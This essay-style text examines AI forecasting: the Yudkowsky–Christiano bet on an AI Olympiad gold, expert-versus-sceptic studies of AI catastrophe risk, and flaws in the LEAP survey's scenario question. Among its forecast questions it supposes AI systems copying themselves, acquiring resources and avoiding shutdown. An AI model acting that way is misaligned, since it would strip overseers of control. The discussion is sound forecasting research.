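Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the Olympiad because someone mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and doubled it. The Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each, split across two sessions of four and a half hours each. About 8% of contestants win gold.

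Christiano, who had been at the 2008 Olympiad, first thought an AI gold by 2025 was out of reach and put the chance at 4%. He raised it to 8% after going through ten past contests and finding that in several of them a machine could win gold without solving the hardest problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the final terms. He put the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the time limits in one of the years from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the two figures as exactly 8% and 16%. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as the sixth unless the mix of subjects pointed to the third. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

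The deadline was still open to interpretation, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which could include an AI built after the contest. Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano explained how he would judge the bet on the page of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market that tracked it. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025 and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. Only complete solutions would count. A laboratory could grade its own answers if the grading looked defensible, but it couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory with a later system, they had not been predicting the same event. At that point traders put the chance of a gold at 45%.

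### July 2025

OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. According to a statement by its researcher Alexander Wei, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the Olympiad's own coordinators graded the answers and that the system kept to the time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's specialised systems had solved four problems, enough for silver, but had needed experts to translate the problems into formal language and two to three days of computation.

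The result met Christiano's conditions as far as anyone outside the companies could tell. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's score. But The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) reports that he said the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing, or whether any human had helped. OpenAI had stayed outside the official process, according to the same article. So there is only the companies' word that they followed the ban on repeated attempts, for instance. Christiano had said beforehand that he would give a laboratory the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest and there was no clear sign of tampering. According to a comment under his post, the market resolved to "yes" with his confirmation.

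Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule. Christiano had assigned this outcome a 96% probability. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for it, so the outcome can't count for or against him.

Another market on nearly the same question shows how much the terms mattered. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists about $1 million of trading on whether any AI would win gold by the end of the year, as determined by two outside competitions. One was the IMO Grand Challenge, which required entrants to make their AI open source before the contest. Yudkowsky had explicitly left that requirement out of his forecast. A "yes" share, which would pay a dollar if the market resolved that way, last traded at about a tenth of a cent.

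### What a factor of two is worth

Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2. An observer who had trusted both forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by 2:1. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1:1 in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit.

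We can calculate how many bets like this it would take to separate the two men, in the same way as for forecasters A and B. If 16% is the right probability, Yudkowsky's average lead per question is

0.16 × ln(0.16/0.08) + 0.84 × ln(0.84/0.92) ≈ 0.034.

Odds of 20:1 require a lead of 3.0. If Yudkowsky's forecast is right, his expected lead would reach that after about 87 independent questions. If Christiano's forecast of 8% is right, he would need about 106. A and B needed only five to eight questions, each with three possible outcomes, because their forecasts were much further apart. Running 87 four-year bets one after another would take almost 350 years. Running them at the same time would be quicker, but the results would be correlated.

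Even 2:1 overstates the bet's value as evidence of who understands AI better, because the two men were forecasting the result of a mathematics contest after at most a few hours' work. Christiano first wrote that an observer who had weighted them equally should give Yudkowsky double weight after a gold. A reader objected that a factor of about 1.05 would be more sensible, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano moved the claim to a footnote and agreed that not updating much would be reasonable.

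### Whether the medal bears on takeoff

Christiano wrote that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of a hard, or abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He gave gold an 8% chance overall. Combined with the first change, that implies a chance of about 13% if takeoff would be hard and about 6% if it wouldn't. The ratio of these two probabilities, about 2.3, measures how strongly a gold medal would support the hard takeoff theory. If no AI had won gold, the same figures would have required him to lower his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28%.

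He also said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. His reason for updating also only partly fits the result. He thought a gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on the smooth growth of machine learning. He had mainly worried about a specialised theorem prover getting lucky in an easy year. The winners were language models, and OpenAI credited general-purpose training and more computing time for each answer. Someone who expects continuous progress could call that ordinary scaling, but OpenAI's researchers also said they had needed a new breakthrough, which fits the opposing view.

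In the same post, Christiano explained why the medal would be little evidence about continuity. His theory is about fields where many people are competing and a lot of money is at stake. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and his theory made no clear prediction.

The progress leading up to the medal doesn't do much to settle the disagreement either. Wei described a steady climb in how long top humans need for the problems AI can solve, from about 0.1 minutes to 1, 10 and then 100 minutes on successive tests. Together with DeepMind's earlier silver medal, this looks continuous. But Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that after any abrupt takeoff, people would be able to find earlier systems that had foreshadowed it, so he can accept a smooth record on mathematics tests without changing his view. His claim is about AI's effect on the world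 once it crosses a threshold, and a medal in a school competition had almost no such effect.

It is even unclear how much progress the medal represented. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who put the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. In May, DeepMind had already reported solving a problem rated 30. Epoch AI concludes that the new models showed greater reliability, but that the contest gave them almost no chance to show a new ability. A moderately hard problem in place of the sixth could have revealed more about the same systems.

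A side bet that Christiano suggested in 2021 would have come closer to testing the theory. He thought that an AI good enough for gold had only a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%, since on his view AI could jump straight past the human level. If Yudkowsky had accepted that figure, a gold with five problems solved would have favoured Christiano by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6:1. Combined with the 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favour from the medal itself, this would have left Yudkowsky ahead by only 1.25:1.

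Commentators did not treat the result as settling the disagreement about takeoff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), was impressed by the medals but wrote that the outcome of the bet was not "super clear cut", because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. A reader of Christiano's post wrote that by the time the bet resolved, they had lost track of which models of AI had led to the disagreement.

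### What the bet was good for

Christiano looked at the problems because he had to give a number, and within days he had abandoned his first opinion. He later attributed that opinion to overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own field, and noted that he had corrected it without seeing any new AI. Just before the 2025 contest he also wrote, perhaps only because of the bet, that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

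The medal was stronger evidence against both men's forecasts than for either. It favors the forecast of someone who gave it 50% in 2022 over Yudkowsky's by about 3:1 and over Christiano's by about 6:1. Many others had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes a series of crowd forecasts in which the median date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Wei had predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier test, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic. But one reader of Christiano's post gave the gold medal 30%, and another guessed that most people working in deep learning would give it a higher probability than Yudkowsky did.

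So the bet gave much better evidence that both men had expected slower progress than about which of them was right about takeoff. Christiano was uneasy about its design from the start. He would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion and his own probability was closer to 50%, and he wanted a larger set of bets.

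## The search for short-term questions that divide sceptics from the worried

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question that would separate their views, and the best they could find was about a mathematics contest. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organised a much longer search, paying people who disagreed about the danger of AI to spend two months looking for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their minds. The participants disagreed about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, but many of them agreed about when advanced AI will arrive.

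### The 2022 tournament

The institute already had reason to doubt that argument would be enough. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. Participants deliberated in four stages, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timeline forecasts with the institute. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Each team also summarised its members' arguments.

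By the end, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other much. They disagreed about other threats too, but less.

The groups disagreed less about when AGI will arrive than about extinction. In Hadshar's figures, superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and the five AI specialists who answered gave 87%. If AI can cause extinction only after AGI arrives, dividing each group's extinction risk by its chance of AGI gives the risk of extinction if AGI arrives. That risk is about 0.5% for superforecasters and about 3.4% for experts, still nearly seven times as high. So the groups' disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century explains little of their disagreement about extinction.

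Forecasts of dates also depended heavily on the definition of AGI. The specialists had given a 46% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, which used AGI to mean cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, specialists gave only a 20% chance of AGI by 2070. More specialists answered the survey than the Bostrom question, so the change in wording may not explain the whole drop.

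Near-term results have not shown which group to believe about extinction. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. An AI won gold in 2025, so both forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by more. But neither group was significantly more accurate over the 38 questions with outcomes so far, and a sample that small could miss a modest difference.

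Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions could not make up for that unfamiliarity. One participant complained that the teams had gone quiet as the months passed.

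### Eight weeks on one disagreement

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these complaints. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. They also recruited 11 worried AI safety researchers and generalists, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the worried participants.

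The sceptics and the worried disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

The project ran through April and May 2023. The sceptics began with a reading list on the case for concern and later questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's positions before looking together for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger question in dispute. The median sceptic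 spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

By the end, the median sceptic had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they had been reassured by how seriously governments and the public were taking AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring, or by the prospect of regulation. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need to see evidence that is about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

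Misunderstanding probably does not explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. For example, both listed the difficulty of killing every last human among the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. But they gave people far more time and help than the tournament did, and the two groups were still more than a hundredfold apart.

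### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe after a "yes". The researchers used these estimates to calculate the probability of catastrophe after a "no".

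They then calculated how far each person expected the answer to move their own view. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. The value of information is

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier gave the average lead of one forecaster over another. Here it measures how much a person's logarithmic score on catastrophe would improve, on average, if they knew the answer to the crux.

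Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the probability that the crux resolves yes at 35%. A yes would raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. The expected information from the question is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would provide 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% of the information she could get, which was a good score by the project's standards.

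A person may learn a lot from a question that does nothing to bring her closer to an opponent. The researchers therefore also calculated a value of discrimination for every pair of one sceptic and one worried participant. It starts from a measure of how far apart two probabilities a and b are, which simplifies to

J(a, b) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b).

The value of discrimination is J today minus the average J after the answer is known. A positive value means the two people should end up closer together. Since they also disagree about how likely a yes is, the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds.

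### One crux worked through

The strongest short-term crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down in the wild. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 pairs, this was the question, in its ten-minute or one-hour form, that would bring their views closest together.

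Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael. Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, for a combined figure of 22.2%.

| | Blake's probability of catastrophe | Yael's probability of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
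| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The average J afterwards is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. That is about 5% below today's 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and say that the crux would close 1.2 points of it. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives about 1.0. Either way, the best question that 22 people found in two months would leave around 95% of this pair's disagreement unresolved.

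If someone finds these abilities by 2030, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. The expected narrowing of their disagreement comes from the more likely case, in which nobody finds the abilities by then and Yael becomes a little less worried.

Yael has no reason to expect any narrowing. With her own 31.5% chance of a yes, her average forecast afterwards is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, or 22.9%, the same as her current forecast. This is true of anyone with consistent probabilities, because someone who expects the evidence to lower their forecast on average should lower it now. The score shows narrowing only because it uses the combined chance of a yes, which is about nine points below hers. This in effect treats her as somewhat too pessimistic about the test results.

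A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. One sceptic discovered this rule during the project. They said on a call that they had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast in the next seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their forecast must be too low, and proposed multiplying it by ten. By the same rule, it would be inconsistent for someone whose forecast is 0.1% to see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%.

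### Which questions did best and worst

The table below lists some of the questions. The information columns show the median share of the maximum possible information that each group expected to get. The last column shows the expected change in the gap for the median pair, measured by J.

| Question, resolving by 2030 unless stated | Chance of yes: worried | Chance of yes: sceptics | Information: worried | Information: sceptics | Gap |
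|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.4% smaller |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.1% smaller |
| The computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.4% smaller |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.6% smaller |
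| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% smaller |
| The US adopts at least four of twelve listed AI policies | 65% | 15% | 0.40% | 0.01% | 7.1% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% | 10.3% larger |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% | 5.3% larger |

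Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably because participants assumed that whatever persuaded people whose reasoning they trusted would persuade them too, and mostly not because they planned to copy their peers. Participants did not extend this assumption to the other side. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, seven would have completely ignored a change of mind by those researchers.

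This is also why that question would probably widen the gap. The worried thought there was a fair chance that the researchers would become more optimistic, and the sceptics thought there was almost none. If the sceptics are right about that, the worried will not get the good news they were hoping for and will become more worried, while the sceptics' views will stay the same. The question about US policies has the same problem.

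Several popular topics hardly mattered. Faster economic growth in the US would not have changed the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. An AI solution to one of a list of famous open mathematical problems would have raised the median sceptic's estimate from 0.10% to 0.12% and made the median worried participant slightly less worried. Public arguments about AI often centre on benchmarks and growth figures like these, so the two groups can see many such results without agreeing more about the risk.

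Group medians hide some of the movement in individual forecasts. From their own best questions, the median sceptic expected to get 9.5% of the possible information and the median worried participant 5.3%. For a worried participant who starts at 25%, the 5.3% figure is roughly equivalent to a question with a one in five chance of lowering her forecast to about 6% and otherwise raising it to about 30%. Such a question would matter a good deal to her but might tell the sceptic she disagrees with nothing useful.

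### Differences that 2030 will not reach

The two groups gave similar odds that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

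The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting this 405 years later than the worried did. The last few per cent of tasks may be important and very hard to automate, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. An AI would need physical skill to control resources in the physical world, and that may come much later than intellectual skill. Societies might also develop powerful AI but decide not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 4%.

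Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The worried gave these a combined probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The groups differed more on timing. For the period before 2100, the worried gave 35% and the sceptics 7.6%. For the centuries after 2200, the worried gave 1% and the sceptics 20%. Timing therefore matters to the dispute about risk, but the relevant date is when AI could overpower humanity, which may be long after it beats people at most intellectual work.

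The question about world output shows how a dispute about dates could end while the dispute about risk continued. Growth above 15% in a single year would be more than twice as fast as in any year since 1960, and would vindicate people who expect AI to transform the economy. The groups' forecasts for 2070 did not overlap, since the lowest worried forecast was 15% and the highest sceptical one was 11.2%. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others that people had learned to control powerful AI.

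These forecasts reflected a disagreement about which side had the burden of proof. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will die out within a lifetime. The worried thought it extraordinary to claim that humans will live safely alongside something more intelligent, given how many species died out after humans arrived.

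A worried participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, described how the two sides calculate the risk differently. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the worried do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance, the sceptic gets a 3% chance of extinction and the worried person gets 97%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so the disagreement must be about which list describes the world, and test results from the next few years provide little evidence about that.

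Evidence can still affect the base rates people use, however. One worried participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after reading that *Homo sapiens* had a less bleak record with other human species than they had thought. That was a larger change than Yael expected from a "no" on the METR question.

The 5% figure doesn't apply to disputes about AI timelines. A question that resolves in 2030 leaves 70 years in which to learn more about catastrophe by 2100, whereas a forecast about rapid progress by 2031 resolves in 2031, provided people agree on how to classify the outcome. But the reasoning about Yael does apply. Two forecasters can expect a piece of evidence to bring them together only if they disagree about how likely it is or what it would mean. Timeline forecasters may also, like these participants, give little weight to changes of mind outside their own camp.

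### Asking questions in sequence

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each crux separately, so they could not tell how people would react if several surprising things happened together. Researchers on another of the institute's projects use conditional trees, which start with one informative question and have a further question on each branch. They build the trees from AI experts' forecasts and look for the combination of questions that is most informative about the risk.

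Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that evaluators will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If they do, her estimate will rise to 40%. If they don't, it will fall to 20%. The next question on the "yes" branch is whether governments quickly restrict such systems, which she thinks has a 40% chance of happening. Restrictions would bring her estimate back to 25%, while inaction would raise it to 50%. On the "no" branch there would be no such systems to restrict, so the next question would be different, perhaps whether the evaluators' tests were good enough to detect the abilities.

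The tree shows a 15% chance that her forecast will double, which the METR question alone would not show. The tree would also help to locate a disagreement, since a sceptic might accept her figures for the tests and dispute only how governments would respond. But each further branch needs another conditional forecast about circumstances nobody has seen, and people may not be good at making these.

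### Whether people would move as they predicted

The sample was small, with eleven people on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly, recruiting one side through a tournament and the other through a funder's contacts, so their opinions can't be generalised to AI researchers or forecasters. When the researchers drew many artificial samples from these 22 people, a few of the top questions kept their ranks, but the order of most of the others was largely noise.

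The scores also rest on people's own predictions of how they would react, and there is little evidence on how accurate such predictions are. The worried participants often expected new AI policies to change their forecasts only slightly, yet three of them lowered their forecasts that spring because of the political response to AI. Predictions could also change with more thought. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The median worried participant put the chance of catastrophe if this happened at 37% in ten-minute answers and 17% in hour-long answers.

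## The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and the panel that will judge them

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly survey on AI. One of its first questions is how fast AI will have progressed by the end of 2030, which is close to what forecasters A and B disagree about. The question is too broad to settle with a single measurement, so the institute has written descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. In December 2030, it will ask a panel of experts which description best matches reality.

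*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, called LEAP. It began in June 2025 and had 339 experts at its public launch that November. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 119 of them worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry and 68 were economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

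### Three descriptions of 2030

The scenarios are about what AI can do, and not about how widely people use it. A capability counts only if some AI system is about as reliable at the task as people who did it professionally in 2025. The computing must also cost no more than such a professional's pay for the same amount of time. The full descriptions run to more than two pages. These are some of their contents:

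| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take a skilled person eight hours | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Automated laboratories with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | Years of work take days, weeks or months and produce, for example, tailor-made cancer cures |
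| Fiction | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car that can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis that go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis 99.9% safer than human drivers, and able to go off-road |
| Household robots | Unload a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any US home as fast as most people | Do this in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

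AI could easily match the rapid scenario in one capability and the slow scenario in another. The survey tells respondents that they may expect slow progress in some capabilities and fast progress in others, and that they should choose the scenario that fits best overall. It gives no rule for weighing different capabilities, such as writing novels and doing household work, against each other.

Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists, at the end of 2030, will choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress", not which scenario they expected themselves. The average expert said that 23% will choose rapid and 28% slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Superforecasters put the rapid share at 14% and the public put it at 26%. All three groups gave moderate the largest share. The experts differed a good deal among themselves. The middle half put the rapid share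 between 10% and 30%, and one in ten put it at 50% or more.

They were predicting the votes of people the institute may not have chosen yet. LEAP is due to run for three years, so it may end about two years before the vote. If the panel is no longer available, or its make-up has changed significantly, the institute will recruit another one. The question specifies a panel with 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. At launch, the panel had 22% computer scientists and 20% economists. This may not matter much, because the institute found hardly more differences between the professions' forecasts than chance would produce. But a losing side could also complain about the choice of voters.

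### A share of the votes is not a probability

The institute first reported these results as the chances that experts gave to each scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares this to misreading an election forecast. If a forecaster in 2020 expected Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote, Biden's chance of winning was not 55%. It might have been 70% or 90%, and nobody could work it out from the vote share alone.

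Two panellists can both forecast 23% for the rapid scenario while expecting very different votes. One is certain that exactly 23% of the voters will choose rapid, so she expects experts to be divided in 2030. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that all the voters will choose rapid and a 77% chance that none will, so he expects the answer to be obvious by then but doesn't know what it will be. Both should answer 23% because the institute penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the vote. The best answer under that rule is the average of the shares a forecaster considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

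If 23% of the panel votes for rapid, the first panellist was right and the second saw something he thought impossible. If everyone votes for rapid, the first was wrong and the second saw an event he had given a 23% chance. But both gave the institute the same number, so it must give them the same score in either case, and the vote can't show which of them understood the situation better.

Most forecasters will be somewhere between these extremes. A forecaster's best answer is

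p × y + (1 − p) × n,

where p is her own probability of rapid progress, y is the share of voters she expects to choose rapid if it happens, and n is the share she expects to choose it even if it doesn't. If she expects every voter to recognise the truth, then y is 100%, n is zero, and her answer equals p. Otherwise it usually differs from p.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal gives the example of a forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would vote for rapid if it happened and 13 if it didn't. The average, weighted by her probabilities, is about 21 votes, or 37% of the panel. So she should give the institute an answer of 37%, although she puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%.

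Forecasters A and B could even give the same answer while disagreeing as much as ever:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Own probability of rapid progress | 40% | 5% |
| Expected vote for rapid if it happens | 50% | 80% |
| Expected vote for rapid if it doesn't | 5% | 20% |
| Answer to the institute | 23% | 23% |

A thinks experts are slow to admit that anything has changed, and B thinks a fifth of them will call any progress rapid. So B expects 20% of the panel to vote for rapid if progress is not rapid, and A expects 50% to do so if it is. Either vote share would be useful evidence to anyone who had the middle rows of this table, but the institute asked only for the last row.

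The experts' average of 23% is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think rapid progress is. If they expect 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario when progress is rapid and 10% to choose it when it isn't, they give rapid progress a probability of about 19%. If they expect 70% and 20%, they give it only 6%. Some of them probably also answered a different question. The institute's own report described the question in two ways, as the chance of rapid progress and as the chance that panellists would choose it, and neither matched the question respondents saw. David Mathers, one of the forecasters who took the survey, admitted on the forum where Bouchard had posted that he had misread it as asking for the chance of each scenario winning the most votes. If most respondents simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, the institute's original description of the question as the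 chance of rapid progress was about right, but nobody can tell from the answers whether they did.

### The argument over the question

Bouchard posted her criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good. Her first complaint was that the slow scenario already requires a great deal of progress. She considered that scenario AGI or nearly so, and put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. She pointed out that the crowd on Metaculus, which she regards as optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, though the Metaculus question had more detailed criteria than the scenario. Respondents who expected less than the slow scenario had no "none of these" option. Bouchard also worried that calling such a demanding scenario "slow" would lead people to expect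 more of AI.

Connacher Murphy, the first author of the LEAP report, replied that "best matching" covers the case where AI falls short of the slow scenario, because slow is still the closest of the three. He said that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and that other LEAP questions allow for much less progress. He also reported that some people, unlike Bouchard, thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. So in 2025, readers of the same text disagreed about whether it described the present or something almost impossible within five years. If such readers are still on the panel in 2030, they could vote differently even if they agree about what AI systems have done.

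Murphy's reply about the closest match is logically correct, but it means that a vote for slow will cover two very different outcomes. AI might have fully matched the slow scenario, or it might have stagnated since 2025. A sceptic who expected stagnation would get the same verdict in both cases.

It is harder to say whether the choice of scenarios influenced the answers. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that respondents can't have found the slow scenario very demanding, since they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered that this reasoning would excuse any result, because if the slow scenario had received 95%, Tereick could have said that respondents had seen past the wording. She thought the only way to find out was to ask different people different versions.

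When researchers have varied the wording of a question, the answers have sometimes differed enormously. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that can do all tasks and 2116 for AI that can do all occupations, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks. In another survey that year, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance when they answered in percentages, but a 1 in 15 million chance when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy thought this second result reflected the difficulty of expressing tiny probabilities. That is a fair objection, since the LEAP answers were nowhere near that small. But he agreed that wording affects surveys, and said LEAP would include tests of it.

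In November 2025 Murphy promised that the institute would add the words "best matching", but still defended reporting the results as probabilities. By early December, after discussions with titotal, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the forum.

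Ezra Karger, who also worked on the report, defended the decision to ask about votes. The institute wants to find out who forecasts well, and it can't score a forecast of rapid progress if people will disagree about whether it happened. They are less likely to disagree about the result of a vote. Karger also imagined a man called Bob who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is useless, but he may still be able to predict what other experts will say. Karger thought the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

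These reasons justify asking about the vote, but they don't justify leaving out other questions. The survey titotal proposed would first ask for each person's own probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress. It would then ask which scenario is likely to win the most votes, and what share of the panel would recognise each scenario if it came about. With these answers, the institute could have told A from B and still had a forecast to score. In a later round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the institute also asked panellists for their timelines to a rapid-progress scenario.

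### One trend, several readings

In explaining their forecasts, several panellists relied on the same trend, the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR measures this length by how long a skilled person would need to do the task. One panellist reasoned that if the trend holds, by 2030 AI will be able to do software tasks that take people weeks or months, and thought this "mostly seems like the moderate progress world". Another also extended the trend to weeks or months of work by the late 2020s, but gave it as a reason to expect the rapid scenario.

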